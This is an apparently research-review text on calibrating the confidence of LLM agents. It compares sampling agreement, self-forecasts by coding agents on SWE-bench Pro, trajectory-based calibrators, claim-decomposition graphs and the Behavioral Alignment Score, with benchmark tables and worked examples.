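If GPT-5 had an independent 79.6% chance of being right in each run, the majority of three runs would be right at least 89% of the time, and all three runs would be right at least 98% of the time when they agreed. The actual figures were 80% for the majority and 88% for unanimous runs. The runs are not independent because they use the same model and prompt, so a misleading question tends to mislead the model each time. For example, if a name in the question fits two people and the model usually picks the wrong one, most runs will search for that person and find consistent but irrelevant facts.

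Drawing more samples does not remove this problem, because the share that agrees approaches the probability of the model's most likely answer, which can be close to 1 even when that answer is wrong. On 5.5% to 10% of Mehta's questions, the model used at most two action sequences and its majority answer was still wrong. Such cases made up 61% of Claude's wrong majority answers but 25% of Llama's. Checking agreement can therefore detect a smaller share of the errors when a model is more consistent.

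Agreement also depends on the temperature, which controls how random each sample is. In a test with 20 questions, Claude produced one action sequence per question at temperature 0 and an average of 1.7 different sequences at temperature 0.7, with 85% accuracy at both. Gemini at first produced identical sequences in over 99% of runs, because the service did not fully apply the temperature until Mehta changed a second setting. Confidence based on agreement among those runs would have been near 1 for every question. Anyone fitting a calibrator to agreement therefore has to keep the sampling settings fixed.

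### Uncertainty inherited from earlier steps

Samples of a single step can also agree because the doubtful decision came earlier. Suppose an agent is equally likely to open either of two folders, and each folder then calls for a different, obvious command. Once it has opened one, ten samples of the next command are all identical, with an entropy of 0. Across complete runs, the commands split evenly, with an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. For two decisions y₁ and y₂, Duan and colleagues write this as

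H(y₂) = H(y₂ | y₁) + I(y₂; y₁)

The first term on the right, here 0, is the uncertainty left once the first decision is known. The second, here 0.69, is called mutual information and is the uncertainty that comes from the first decision.

Measuring the inherited part directly would require following every branch. UProp instead samples ten decisions at each step, carries out one of them, and estimates the inherited part from how similar the other samples are to it. The later step's samples cancel out of the resulting formula, so the estimate is the same whether or not the earlier choice affects the later one. For example, if both folders required the same command, nothing would be inherited, but UProp would still add uncertainty for the choice of folder.

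Duan and colleagues tested UProp with five models on 144 Linux tasks and 200 multi-step reasoning questions. Its average AUROC on the Linux tasks was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best rival, which averages the negative log-probabilities of the samples. On the questions, UProp scored 0.628 and the rival 0.593. Semantic entropy, which groups samples by meaning, did no better than the simpler average, scoring 0.738 on the Linux tasks and 0.574 on the questions. UProp led for four of the five models on each dataset, so it plausibly has a small real advantage. But it uses ten runs with ten samples per step, or about 800 sampled decisions for an eight-step task.

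### When failed runs agree

Bouchard and Chauhan tested agreement on 478 tasks that require several tool calls, most of them in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. For each of five models, they scored one run at temperature 0 and compared it with three more runs at temperature 0.7. They measured agreement in the final messages, the types of action, and the outcomes as judged by a language model.

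| Source of confidence | Average AUROC | Extra cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Final messages | 0.603 | three runs |
| Types of action | 0.705 | three runs |
| Judged outcomes | 0.686 | three runs and three judge calls |
| The model's assessment of its own run | 0.691 | one model call |

The figure for types of action is inflated because it uses the best of four measures for each combination of model and task collection. The self-assessment figure uses the better of two, and the figure for judged outcomes involves no such selection. On average, three extra runs ranked the results about as well as one extra question to the model. But for one model on the airline tasks, agreement scored 0.868 while self-assessment did worse than guessing, so the better method depends on the model and the task.

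Agreement between judged outcomes fell to 0.342 for GPT-4o-mini on the telephone tasks, of which it solved only 11%. Failed runs often agree with each other, which makes agreement most misleading on tasks the model rarely solves. Across the customer-service tasks, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs of successful runs, but also in 40% of pairs of failed ones. Suppose these rates hold for a task that the model solves one time in ten, and that a success and a failure never count as the same outcome. A successful run then agrees with about 10% of the others (0.1 × 0.95) and a failed run with 36% (0.9 × 0.40), so the failure gets the higher confidence. For a task that the model solves seven times in ten, the shares are 67% and 12%, so the success gets the higher confidence.

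### Sampling verdicts instead of actions

Once a run is finished, software can ask a model several times whether the run succeeded, instead of sampling the actions again. This requires no reruns and can't change the environment. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with the paper's own claim-by-claim method. Qwen-3.8 27B read the record of each run and gave ten true-or-false verdicts, reasoning before each one. The share of "true" verdicts served as the confidence that the run had succeeded. The runs came from agents built on three other models and covered software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified), office workflows (EnterpriseOps-Gym) and long tasks requiring specialised skills (SkillsBench). The table compares the ten verdicts with a single probability stated by the same model.

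| Benchmark | Success rate | ECE, ten verdicts | ECE, one stated probability | AUROC, ten verdicts | AUROC, one stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.3% | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 39.2% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| SkillsBench | 48.9% | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Sampling ten true-or-false verdicts did worse than asking for one stated probability on two of the three benchmarks and only slightly better on the third. Always answering "true" on SWE-Bench Verified would have given an ECE of 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.5, close to the actual results, so the model probably did this for most runs. A model that assigns success an 80% probability may answer "true" all ten times, because "true" is its best guess each time. The share of "true" verdicts would then be 100%, while a stated probability could still reflect the 20% chance of failure.

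Sampled actions and sampled verdicts also draw on different evidence. A rerun can take another path and meet an error message that the first run missed, whereas ten verdicts all rest on the same record. If the agent never ran the test that would have exposed its mistake, none of the verdicts can reflect the result. A failed run with ten "true" verdicts has a confidence of 1, so no threshold will reject it. In King and colleagues' comparison, such false agreement did heavy damage to the scores. They used a measure that averages the gains and losses from accepting runs at different thresholds, where rejecting everything scores 0. The ten verdicts scored between −7.6 and −13.9, while the single stated probability scored between 0.27 and −0.57. The comparison used only one judging model, so another might do better.

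## Coding agents that forecast their own success

King and colleagues asked for confidence only after a run finished. Kaddour and colleagues also asked before and during the work. They randomly selected 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of changes to real software projects. A patch succeeds if it passes the tests for the requested change without breaking existing functions. The tasks require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. The agents ran on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5.

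### What each estimating agent could see

One agent wrote each patch, and separate agents running on the same model estimated its chance of success. Differences between the estimates therefore come from the information and instructions each estimating agent received, not from differences in model capability.

| Time of estimate | What the agent sees | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | Task description and original code | Explore the code, then estimate |
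| During the work | The run so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps | Judge whether the approach is sound and whether there are signs of confusion |
| After the work | Task description, patch and patched code | Review the patch, then estimate |
| After the work, bug search | The same | Look for edge cases, failure modes and gaps, report them, then estimate |

The estimating agents could read files and the code's history and search the code, but none could run the tests. For estimates made before the work began, Kaddour and colleagues blocked execution because an agent that tried a solution might judge that attempt instead of the difficulty of the task. The agents that reviewed a finished patch did not see the run that produced it, including any approaches the coding agent had tried and abandoned.

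### Predicted and actual success

The table gives the average confidence at each stage. Kaddour and colleagues report some of these values as the gap between confidence and success, so the averages before the work and in the bug search may be off by a percentage point.

| Model | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | Bug search | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% | 35% |
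| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% | 27% |

After finishing the work, the agents overestimated their success by 38, 55 and 34 points. Most of the large errors were overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed patches were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful ones were below 0.3. Software that accepted every patch given a confidence of at least 0.7 in the ordinary review would have accepted 72% of the failed patches.

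A preference for their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence. In a small test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini each overestimated the other's patches as well as their own. GPT's average estimate of the chance of success was 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's was 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, and those patches did pass more often in the main test.

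Faulty tests may account for some of the recorded failures. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks and estimates that about 30% are broken. Some tests require details missing from the task description, so they reject working patches. Others check too little and pass incomplete ones. Even if the tests had wrongly rejected correct patches from every agent on 30 of the 100 tasks, the true success rates would be 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the average confidences of 73%, 77% and 61%. Broken tests are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. They may distort the AUROC more, because randomly wrong labels pull it towards 0.5 even when the estimates rank the patches well.

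Agents can also submit a patch on every attempt at a task without ever solving it. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), four models attempted 50 tasks from the older SWE-bench Verified collection, five times each. On 19 of these tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs and none passed. Llama 4 Maverick did the same on 33. Submitting a patch, even on every attempt, is thus weak evidence that the agent has solved the task.

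### Before the patch or after it

| Model | Estimate | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of flat confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Before | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | After | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Bug search | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Before | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | After | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
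| Gemini 3 Pro | Bug search | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Before | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | After | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Bug search | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The last column is calculated from each model's success rate. A flat confidence equal to that rate beats all nine sets of estimates.

For all three models, the AUROC was slightly higher for forecasts made before the work than for ordinary reviews after it, although the reviewers had more information. But the 95% intervals overlap widely. For GPT, the interval is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, it is 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. If timing made no difference, three independent comparisons would still all favour the earlier forecast one time in eight, and these comparisons aren't even independent, because they use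 the same tasks.

A sample of 100 tasks is large enough to establish the overconfidence, because a 35% success rate is uncertain by about 9 points either way, far less than the 38-point gap between predicted and actual success. The sample is too small to show which estimate ranks patches better, because Gemini solved only 22 tasks and Claude 27. Halving the width of the AUROC confidence intervals would take about four times as many tasks.

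Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. Their example is a request to add a dark-mode option to qutebrowser, a web browser. Before the work began, the estimating agent put the chance of success at 45%. It thought the biggest risk was that the coding agent would need the exact name of a setting inside Chromium, the browser engine, and couldn't look it up. The finished patch failed, but its reviewer had put the chance of success at 82%, noting that the patch added the new option and handled different versions, and that its "logic seems sound".

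The averages don't show a general jump of this kind. Between the first forecast and the review, average confidence rose by 3 points for GPT but fell by 3 for Claude and by 22 for Gemini. A plausible patch could still make the ranking worse by raising confidence in some failures and lowering it in some successes, but the evidence for this is weak.

A larger experiment had different results. Barkan, Black and Sourbut's *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on 499 SWE-bench Verified tasks, asking for the probability of success after every tool call and again after submission. Four models, all from OpenAI, had a significantly higher AUROC after submission than after the first call. These agents could run code and judged their own work in the same conversation, so their final estimates could draw on error messages and test output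 that the reviewers of SWE-bench Pro patches did not have.

Combining forecasts from before and after the work can improve calibration without giving the best ranking. Taking the lower of the two reduced the ECE, compared with the review alone, from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that the more cautious estimate is usually right when the two differ, but when most patches fail, almost any lower estimate is closer to the outcome. Taking the higher forecast gave a better ranking, with an AUROC of 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude, compared with 0.57 and 0.54 for the lower one. With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance.

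### Falling confidence during a run

Average confidence dropped by 20 points for GPT and Gemini and by 41 for Claude between 25% and 75% of the way through a run's steps. It fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. The drop did little to distinguish runs that would fail from those that would succeed, because average confidence in the two groups stayed within 5 points throughout.

Claude's confidence fell further in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). The difference is statistically significant, but a drop in confidence would need to be larger in failed runs to serve as a warning. Claude's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52 over the same period, so its confidence was probably higher in the successful runs at first, and then that difference shrank. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, the only improvement among the three models.

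The decline brought average confidence closer to the actual success rate. GPT's ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.19, and Claude's average confidence ended 10 points below its success rate. But software that used these estimates to stop bad runs would have stopped good ones too. Claude's estimates at the last checkpoint averaged 17%, so at most about a third of them can have reached 50%. A rule that ended every run below 50% would have ended at least about two thirds of the runs, and the estimates did little to separate those that would succeed from those that would fail.

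Confidence rose again once the patch was finished, from 17% to 61% for Claude. Different agents made these two estimates. The agent at the last checkpoint read an unfinished run and had instructions to look for signs of confusion, while the reviewer saw the complete patch without the false starts that preceded it.

In the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, confidence mostly moved the other way. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they later solved and slowly on those they later failed, so their AUROC rose early in the run and then fell below its starting value. These agents rated their own progress and had a count of how many of their 70 tool calls remained. The opposite trends suggest that whether confidence rises or falls depends heavily on who is asked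 for the estimate and how.

### Looking for bugs

Every model was better calibrated with the bug-finding prompt than with the ordinary review. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one task, the agent had to make an identifier available in Open Library, an online book catalogue. The ordinary reviewer saw a one-line addition that matched how similar identifiers were handled and estimated an 85% chance of success. The agent looking for bugs followed the data further and found that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the response. It estimated a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

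When an agent is overconfident, lowering its average confidence improves calibration even if it has found no real bugs. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how much the prompt lowered confidence in successful patches and in failed ones.

| Model | Drop for successful patches | Drop for failed patches | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
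| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

For GPT, the prompt lowered the estimates for both groups by about the same amount, and the AUROC did not improve. Platt scaling of the ordinary review's estimates reduced the ECE much further, to 0.01, without changing their order. The ECE would probably be higher on new tasks. Even a constant confidence equal to the true success rate would differ from the observed rate on 100 new tasks by about 0.04 on average, so Kaddour and colleagues probably fitted and tested the curve on the same tasks. Their main point still holds, because a fitted curve can lower all the estimates at almost no cost. The bug search cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary review.

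For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failed patches than on successful ones, and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude. One would expect this if the agents had found real faults, and a curve fitted to the old estimates couldn't have produced it. But neither difference is statistically significant. The new confidences were also still too high, by 40 points for Gemini and 20 for Claude, so they would need recalibration too.

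The bug search also reduced agreement between the three models, although agreement was not a reliable sign of success with or without it. Before the work, all three forecasts fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. Nearly all of the shared predictions must have been of success, since Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%. With the bug-finding prompt, the models agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Some of this improvement may have come from predicting failure more often, since most attempts failed.

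### Small and large models on terminal tasks

Forecasting may be harder for small models, which developers like to run locally because they are cheap and fast. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared GLM-5.2, a large open model, with two 9-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B (a version of Qwen trained further on terminal tasks). They used two benchmarks, TBLite, which has 100 tasks, and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89. The tasks require an agent to configure systems, repair code or process data from a command line.

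Each model saw only the task description and replied with a single number, without exploring the environment. Suvarna and colleagues averaged five such forecasts per task and compared the average with the results of 32 attempts. Using 32 attempts gives a much better estimate of the true chance of success on each task than the single patch per task in the SWE-bench Pro experiment. In the table, the predicted rate is the actual rate plus the reported gap.

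| Tasks | Model | Predicted | Actual | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 13 |
| TBLite | Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 22 |
| TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 38 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 77% | 62% | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 56% | 32% | 24 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 63% | 22% | 41 |

GLM-5.2's gap is smaller because it solved more tasks, not because its forecasts were lower. On TBLite, its forecasts were 6 points higher than Qwen's, while its success rate was 31 points higher. For example, both models predicted 88% on a task involving authentication over a network connection, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. On another task, the forecasts matched the models' abilities well. Qwen predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times.

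The forecasts did respond to the difficulty of the collection. From TBLite to Terminal-Bench 2.1, each model's average forecast fell by only 2 or 3 points less than its success rate. Whether the forecasts also separated easy from hard tasks within a collection is less clear, because Suvarna and colleagues report Brier scores but no AUROC. If b is the success rate, a flat forecast of c has a Brier score of

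b(1 − b) + (c − b)²

If each model had given every TBLite task the same forecast, equal to its average prediction, the scores would have been about 0.21 for GLM-5.2, 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.39 for Qwen. The actual scores were 0.21, 0.30 and 0.40. Varying the forecasts from task to task therefore didn't visibly improve the scores, and the differences between models come almost entirely from their success rates and how overconfident they were. A small model that used such forecasts to decide when to pass a task to a larger one would keep many tasks it can't solve.

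### Using a forecast to turn down work

Barkan and colleagues asked language models to forecast their success on each of the 1,140 short Python tasks in BigCodeBench. They switched off reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved the task before giving its forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. More capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident, while the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

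The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts, each for one task. The model stated its probability of success and accepted or declined. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. The record of earlier contracts stayed in the prompt. The tasks came in equal proportions from those that every model originally tested had solved and those that every one had failed. Accepting everything, declining everything or accepting at random would earn nothing on average. Perfect forecasts would earn $0.50 per contract offered.

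Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract. Its profits rose, although its AUROC did not improve. It could already distinguish good contracts from bad ones to some extent, but at first it accepted too many to benefit from this. GPT-4.1 kept accepting at nearly the same rate despite repeated failures, and its profit stayed near zero.

All models' decisions closely followed a threshold on their own stated probabilities, so the poor results came mainly from the forecasts, not from a failure to act on them. Most models required a higher probability than the payoffs called for, which partly offset their overconfidence. The contracts were probably easier to tell apart than real work, because the task selection excluded tasks that some models could solve and others could not.

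### Forecasts by newer models

Overconfidence may shrink simply because agents get better at the tasks. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. GPT-5.2-Codex gave itself a 73% chance of success on average, which would be underconfident for an agent that passes 80% of its tasks.

Something like this may have happened between two Claude models. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, had agents rebuild programs from a compiled version and its documentation, then asked them to score their own work from 0 to 100. They compared this number with the share of hidden tests passed, so it is a forecast of quality, not a probability of success. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 65% of the tests on average and overrated itself by about 20 points. Claude Opus 5 passed 97% and usually underrated itself by more than 10. Both models therefore gave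 themselves scores somewhere in the 80s, and most of the change came from better work. (The two experiments also asked for the score in slightly different ways.)

OpenAI's models were still overconfident. GPT-5.5's scores for its own work were about 20 points too high, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs that passed fewer than half the tests. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports similar overconfidence in question answering. GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find.

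Forecasts that are cautious on average can still be far off on single tasks. When Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to rebuild the PHP interpreter, both detected that the work had gone badly and lowered their predicted scores to about 70%. Their actual scores were 7% and 14.5%.

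## Finished runs: judging the whole record before accepting the result

Kaddour and colleagues asked agents to review finished patches without showing them the runs that had produced the patches. A run can contain evidence about its result, such as a test the agent gave up on. Two methods from 2026 use the whole trajectory to produce one confidence score for the task. Holistic Trajectory Calibration trains a calibrator on the token probabilities of past runs with known outcomes. In Confidence Reasoning Graphs, a language model reads the record and rates claims about it, so the method needs no labelled runs.

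### Features from the token probabilities of a run

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, compute 48 features from the token probabilities of a run. They describe each step by its average token confidence and by how unevenly confidence is spread over its tokens, then summarise how these values change across the run.

| Group | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | average change in confidence between steps, largest drop |
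| Position | 14 | confidence and its spread in the first and last steps |
| Stability | 10 | average spread within steps, variation in that spread |
| Structure | 5 | number of steps, tokens per step |

Suppose the average token confidence in a three-step run is 0.9, then 0.5, then 0.8. A score based only on the last step would be 0.8. The features also record the drop of 0.4 in the middle and the net change of −0.1, either of which may be more common in failed runs. (By the paper's own definitions, four of the 48 features duplicate others.)

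A logistic regression, as in one version of MICE, turns these features into a probability. With 48 weights and a few hundred runs, it can easily fit chance patterns, so Zhang and colleagues penalise large weights. One version of their method shrinks all the weights, and the other sets many to zero, leaving an average of 5 to 23 features, depending on the benchmark.

The eight benchmarks consist mostly of questions with a single answer. SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA test factual knowledge, while MATH500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam test mathematics and expert knowledge. GAIA contains tasks for a general assistant that often require planning and several tools. Zhang and colleagues used 500 labelled runs per benchmark, except for GPQA (448) and GAIA (165), and tested each calibrator on runs it had not been trained on. A language model judged whether the answers were right, and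 its judgments matched those of human experts in 90% to 95% of the cases checked.

The table compares the version with fewer features with simpler scores on three benchmarks.

| Confidence | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC | GPQA ECE | GPQA AUROC | Last Exam ECE | Last Exam AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Tokens of the last step | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
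| Tokens of the last step, temperature-scaled | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| Tokens of the whole run | 0.110 | 0.692 | 0.414 | 0.649 | 0.685 | 0.551 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

The large drop in ECE on Humanity's Last Exam comes from a lopsided comparison. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every confidence by one fitted constant, so it can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. The ECE and Brier scores of the simpler methods imply that the agent solved only about 10% of these questions. No temperature could have brought confidences above 0.5 down to that level, but Platt scaling probably could have, because it can shift all the log-odds down. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.1 would produce a Brier score of 0.09, the same as Holistic Trajectory Calibration achieved.

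The gains in ranking on SimpleQA and GPQA are better evidence that the features help. AUROC on these two benchmarks was 0.05 to 0.06 higher than for the best simple score, and recalibrating a single score with an increasing curve could not have produced that gain. Across all eight benchmarks, AUROC ranged from 0.64 on Humanity's Last Exam to 0.82 on MATH500. ECE was highest on GAIA (0.142), which had the fewest labelled runs.

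Zhang and colleagues also pooled the runs from seven benchmarks and reached an AUROC of 0.843, higher than on any single one. The five structural features alone reached 0.783. Both figures probably overstate how well the method ranks runs from the same benchmark. If runs on hard benchmarks tend to be longer, a run's length helps identify its benchmark and therefore its likely success rate.

Computing the features takes only milliseconds. Most of the effort goes into collecting labelled runs, and a calibrator fitted on one benchmark can be badly miscalibrated on another. The method also requires token probabilities, so it can't be used with agents built on models such as Claude.

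### Tests on commands, databases and code

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested Holistic Trajectory Calibration on tasks closer to an agent's everyday work. Three small open models attempted 200 command-line tasks, 1,014 database questions and 971 short Python problems. Automatic checks decided whether each run had succeeded, so the labels did not depend on a language model's judgement.

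The AUROC ranged from 0.575 to 0.800 across the nine combinations of model and task type. In eight of them, the Brier score beat the score from giving every run a confidence equal to the success rate. Most scores in the earlier sections did not beat that baseline. Predicting the outcome from token probabilities across a run can therefore work for both actions and questions.

The model's internal activations were usually even more informative. Mammen and colleagues took the last layer's activations at the end of each action, averaged them over the run, compressed them to 64 numbers and fitted a logistic model. This probe had an AUROC of 0.650 to 0.842 and ranked runs better than Holistic Trajectory Calibration in eight of the nine combinations. It works only for models whose activations are accessible.

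A third method illustrates how misleading a low ECE can be. It recalibrates a single score based on the token probabilities of the run. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, it gave these results:

| Tasks | Success rate | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of flat confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 22.5% | 0.006 | 0.482 | 0.175 | 0.174 |
| Python | 35.6% | 0.002 | 0.520 | 0.230 | 0.229 |

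The calibration is almost perfect, but the confidences rank successful runs above failed ones no better than chance. When the raw score does not predict success, the fitted curve is nearly flat, and every run gets a confidence close to the success rate. Holistic Trajectory Calibration had a higher ECE on the same runs (0.075 and 0.038) but ranked them better, with AUROCs of 0.698 and 0.645.

### From one claim to several

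Confidence Reasoning Graphs, by King and colleagues, start with the claim that the agent accomplished its task. In the paper's running example, a coding agent has to repair the function `average`, whose loop stops one number too early. For 1, 2 and 3, it returns 1.5 instead of 2.

1. **Split the claim.** A language model divides the claim into smaller ones that are all true exactly when the original is true. Here it might produce "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". It then restates general claims in terms of the task. The claim about the bug becomes a claim that the new loop processes every intended position in the list exactly once.
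2. **Attach evidence.** The model searches the record for steps that bear on each claim and labels them as supporting it, undermining it or leaving it unverified. At step 14, the agent runs the repaired function and gets the expected output, which supports the claim about the loop. In steps 20 to 25, it gives up on the project's test suite because a required package won't install. The model attaches these steps to the same claim, with the label "unverified".
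3. **Rate each claim.** In a separate call for each claim, a model reads the evidence and a shortened record and states a probability. The prompt warns against treating an unverified claim as false. Suppose the ratings are 0.95 for the loop and 0.80 for the absence of new defects.
4. **Multiply.** The confidence that the task succeeded is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76.

For m final claims with ratings c₁ to c_m, the method returns

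P(success | trajectory) ≈ c₁ × c₂ × … × c_m

The product assumes that the claims are independent given the trajectory, meaning that for someone who has read the record, learning that one claim is true does not change the probability of the others. It also assumes that the split into claims is exact and that the ratings are accurate. If ten claims are each rated 0.95, the product is 0.60, but without the independence assumption the probability of success could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95.

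### Better calibration, modest ranking

King and colleagues tested the graphs on the same runs they used to test repeated verdicts, which covered software repairs, office workflows and skill-based tasks. Either Qwen-3.8 27B or GPT-5.6 Sol built the graph and rated the claims. For comparison, each model also read the record and stated a single confidence level directly.

| Confidence | SWE-bench Verified ECE | SWE-bench Verified AUROC | EnterpriseOps-Gym ECE | EnterpriseOps-Gym AUROC | SkillsBench ECE | SkillsBench AUROC |
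|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, Qwen | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Stated, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Token probability of last action | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Graph, Qwen | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Graph, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.65 |

Directly stated confidence was far too high on the harder benchmarks. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, GPT-5.6 Sol's average stated confidence must have been about 97%, although only 39% of the runs succeeded, and its confidence ranked the runs no better than guessing. Compared with Qwen's stated confidence, its graphs cut the ECE by half on SWE-bench Verified and by about three quarters on the other two benchmarks. These reductions held up when King and colleagues repeatedly resampled the tasks.

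Qwen's graphs did not rank the runs better than its stated confidence did. On SWE-bench Verified, the graphs had an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.66 for stated confidence, and resampling suggests the difference is real. The other two benchmarks showed no clear difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's graphs ranked runs at least as well as Qwen's on every benchmark but were less well calibrated.

The token-probability score on SWE-bench Verified also had low ECE without discrimination, though no calibrator was used. King and colleagues could not obtain token probabilities from every agent's own model, so they calculated the probability Qwen assigned to the wording of the agent's last action. These scores varied little and happened to average 0.69, close to the 73% success rate. Scoring the first action instead gave an average of 0.43 and an ECE of 0.30, with practically the same AUROC (0.48). Bouchard and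 Chauhan recommend that developers retest such scores on whole runs and pay attention to how they combine probabilities from different steps.

### The value of decisions based on the confidence

The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) measures what a user would gain by accepting or rejecting results based on their confidence. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 point for accepting a correct result, 0 for rejecting any result, and −t/(1 − t) for accepting a wrong one, where t is the confidence threshold. The tool-calling utility uses the same payoffs.

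BAS averages the points over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A user accepts a result with confidence c whenever the threshold is at most c, so a right result earns c on average. A wrong one earns

−∫₀ᶜ t/(1 − t) dt = c + ln(1 − c)

If the result is wrong, the score is c + ln(1 − c), where c is the stated confidence. This is −0.19 for a confidence of 0.5, −1.40 for 0.9 and −3.62 for 0.99. If the true probability of success is p, the expected score is c + (1 − p) · ln(1 − c), which is highest at c = p, so honest confidence scores best on average. Overconfidence lowers the score much more than underconfidence, because rejecting a good result only forgoes its gain.

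Suppose eight of ten runs succeed. One method gives all ten a confidence of 0.9, so its ECE is 0.1. Another gives one of the failed runs 0.9999 and each of the other nine runs 8/9. Its ECE is also 0.1, because the nine match their success rate and the tenth is off by almost 1. The Brier scores are close too, at 0.17 and 0.19. But the first method's BAS is 0.44 and the second's is −0.24, because a user with strict requirements would accept the failed run and lose heavily.

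The table shows BAS for King and colleagues' methods. The last row, calculated from the success rates, shows the BAS when every run on a benchmark is given the same confidence.

| Confidence | SWE-bench Verified | EnterpriseOps-Gym | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.04 | −2.48 | −2.17 |
| Stated, Qwen | 0.27 | −0.57 | −0.33 |
| Token probability of last action | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
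| Graph, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Graph, Qwen | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Flat, at the success rate | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

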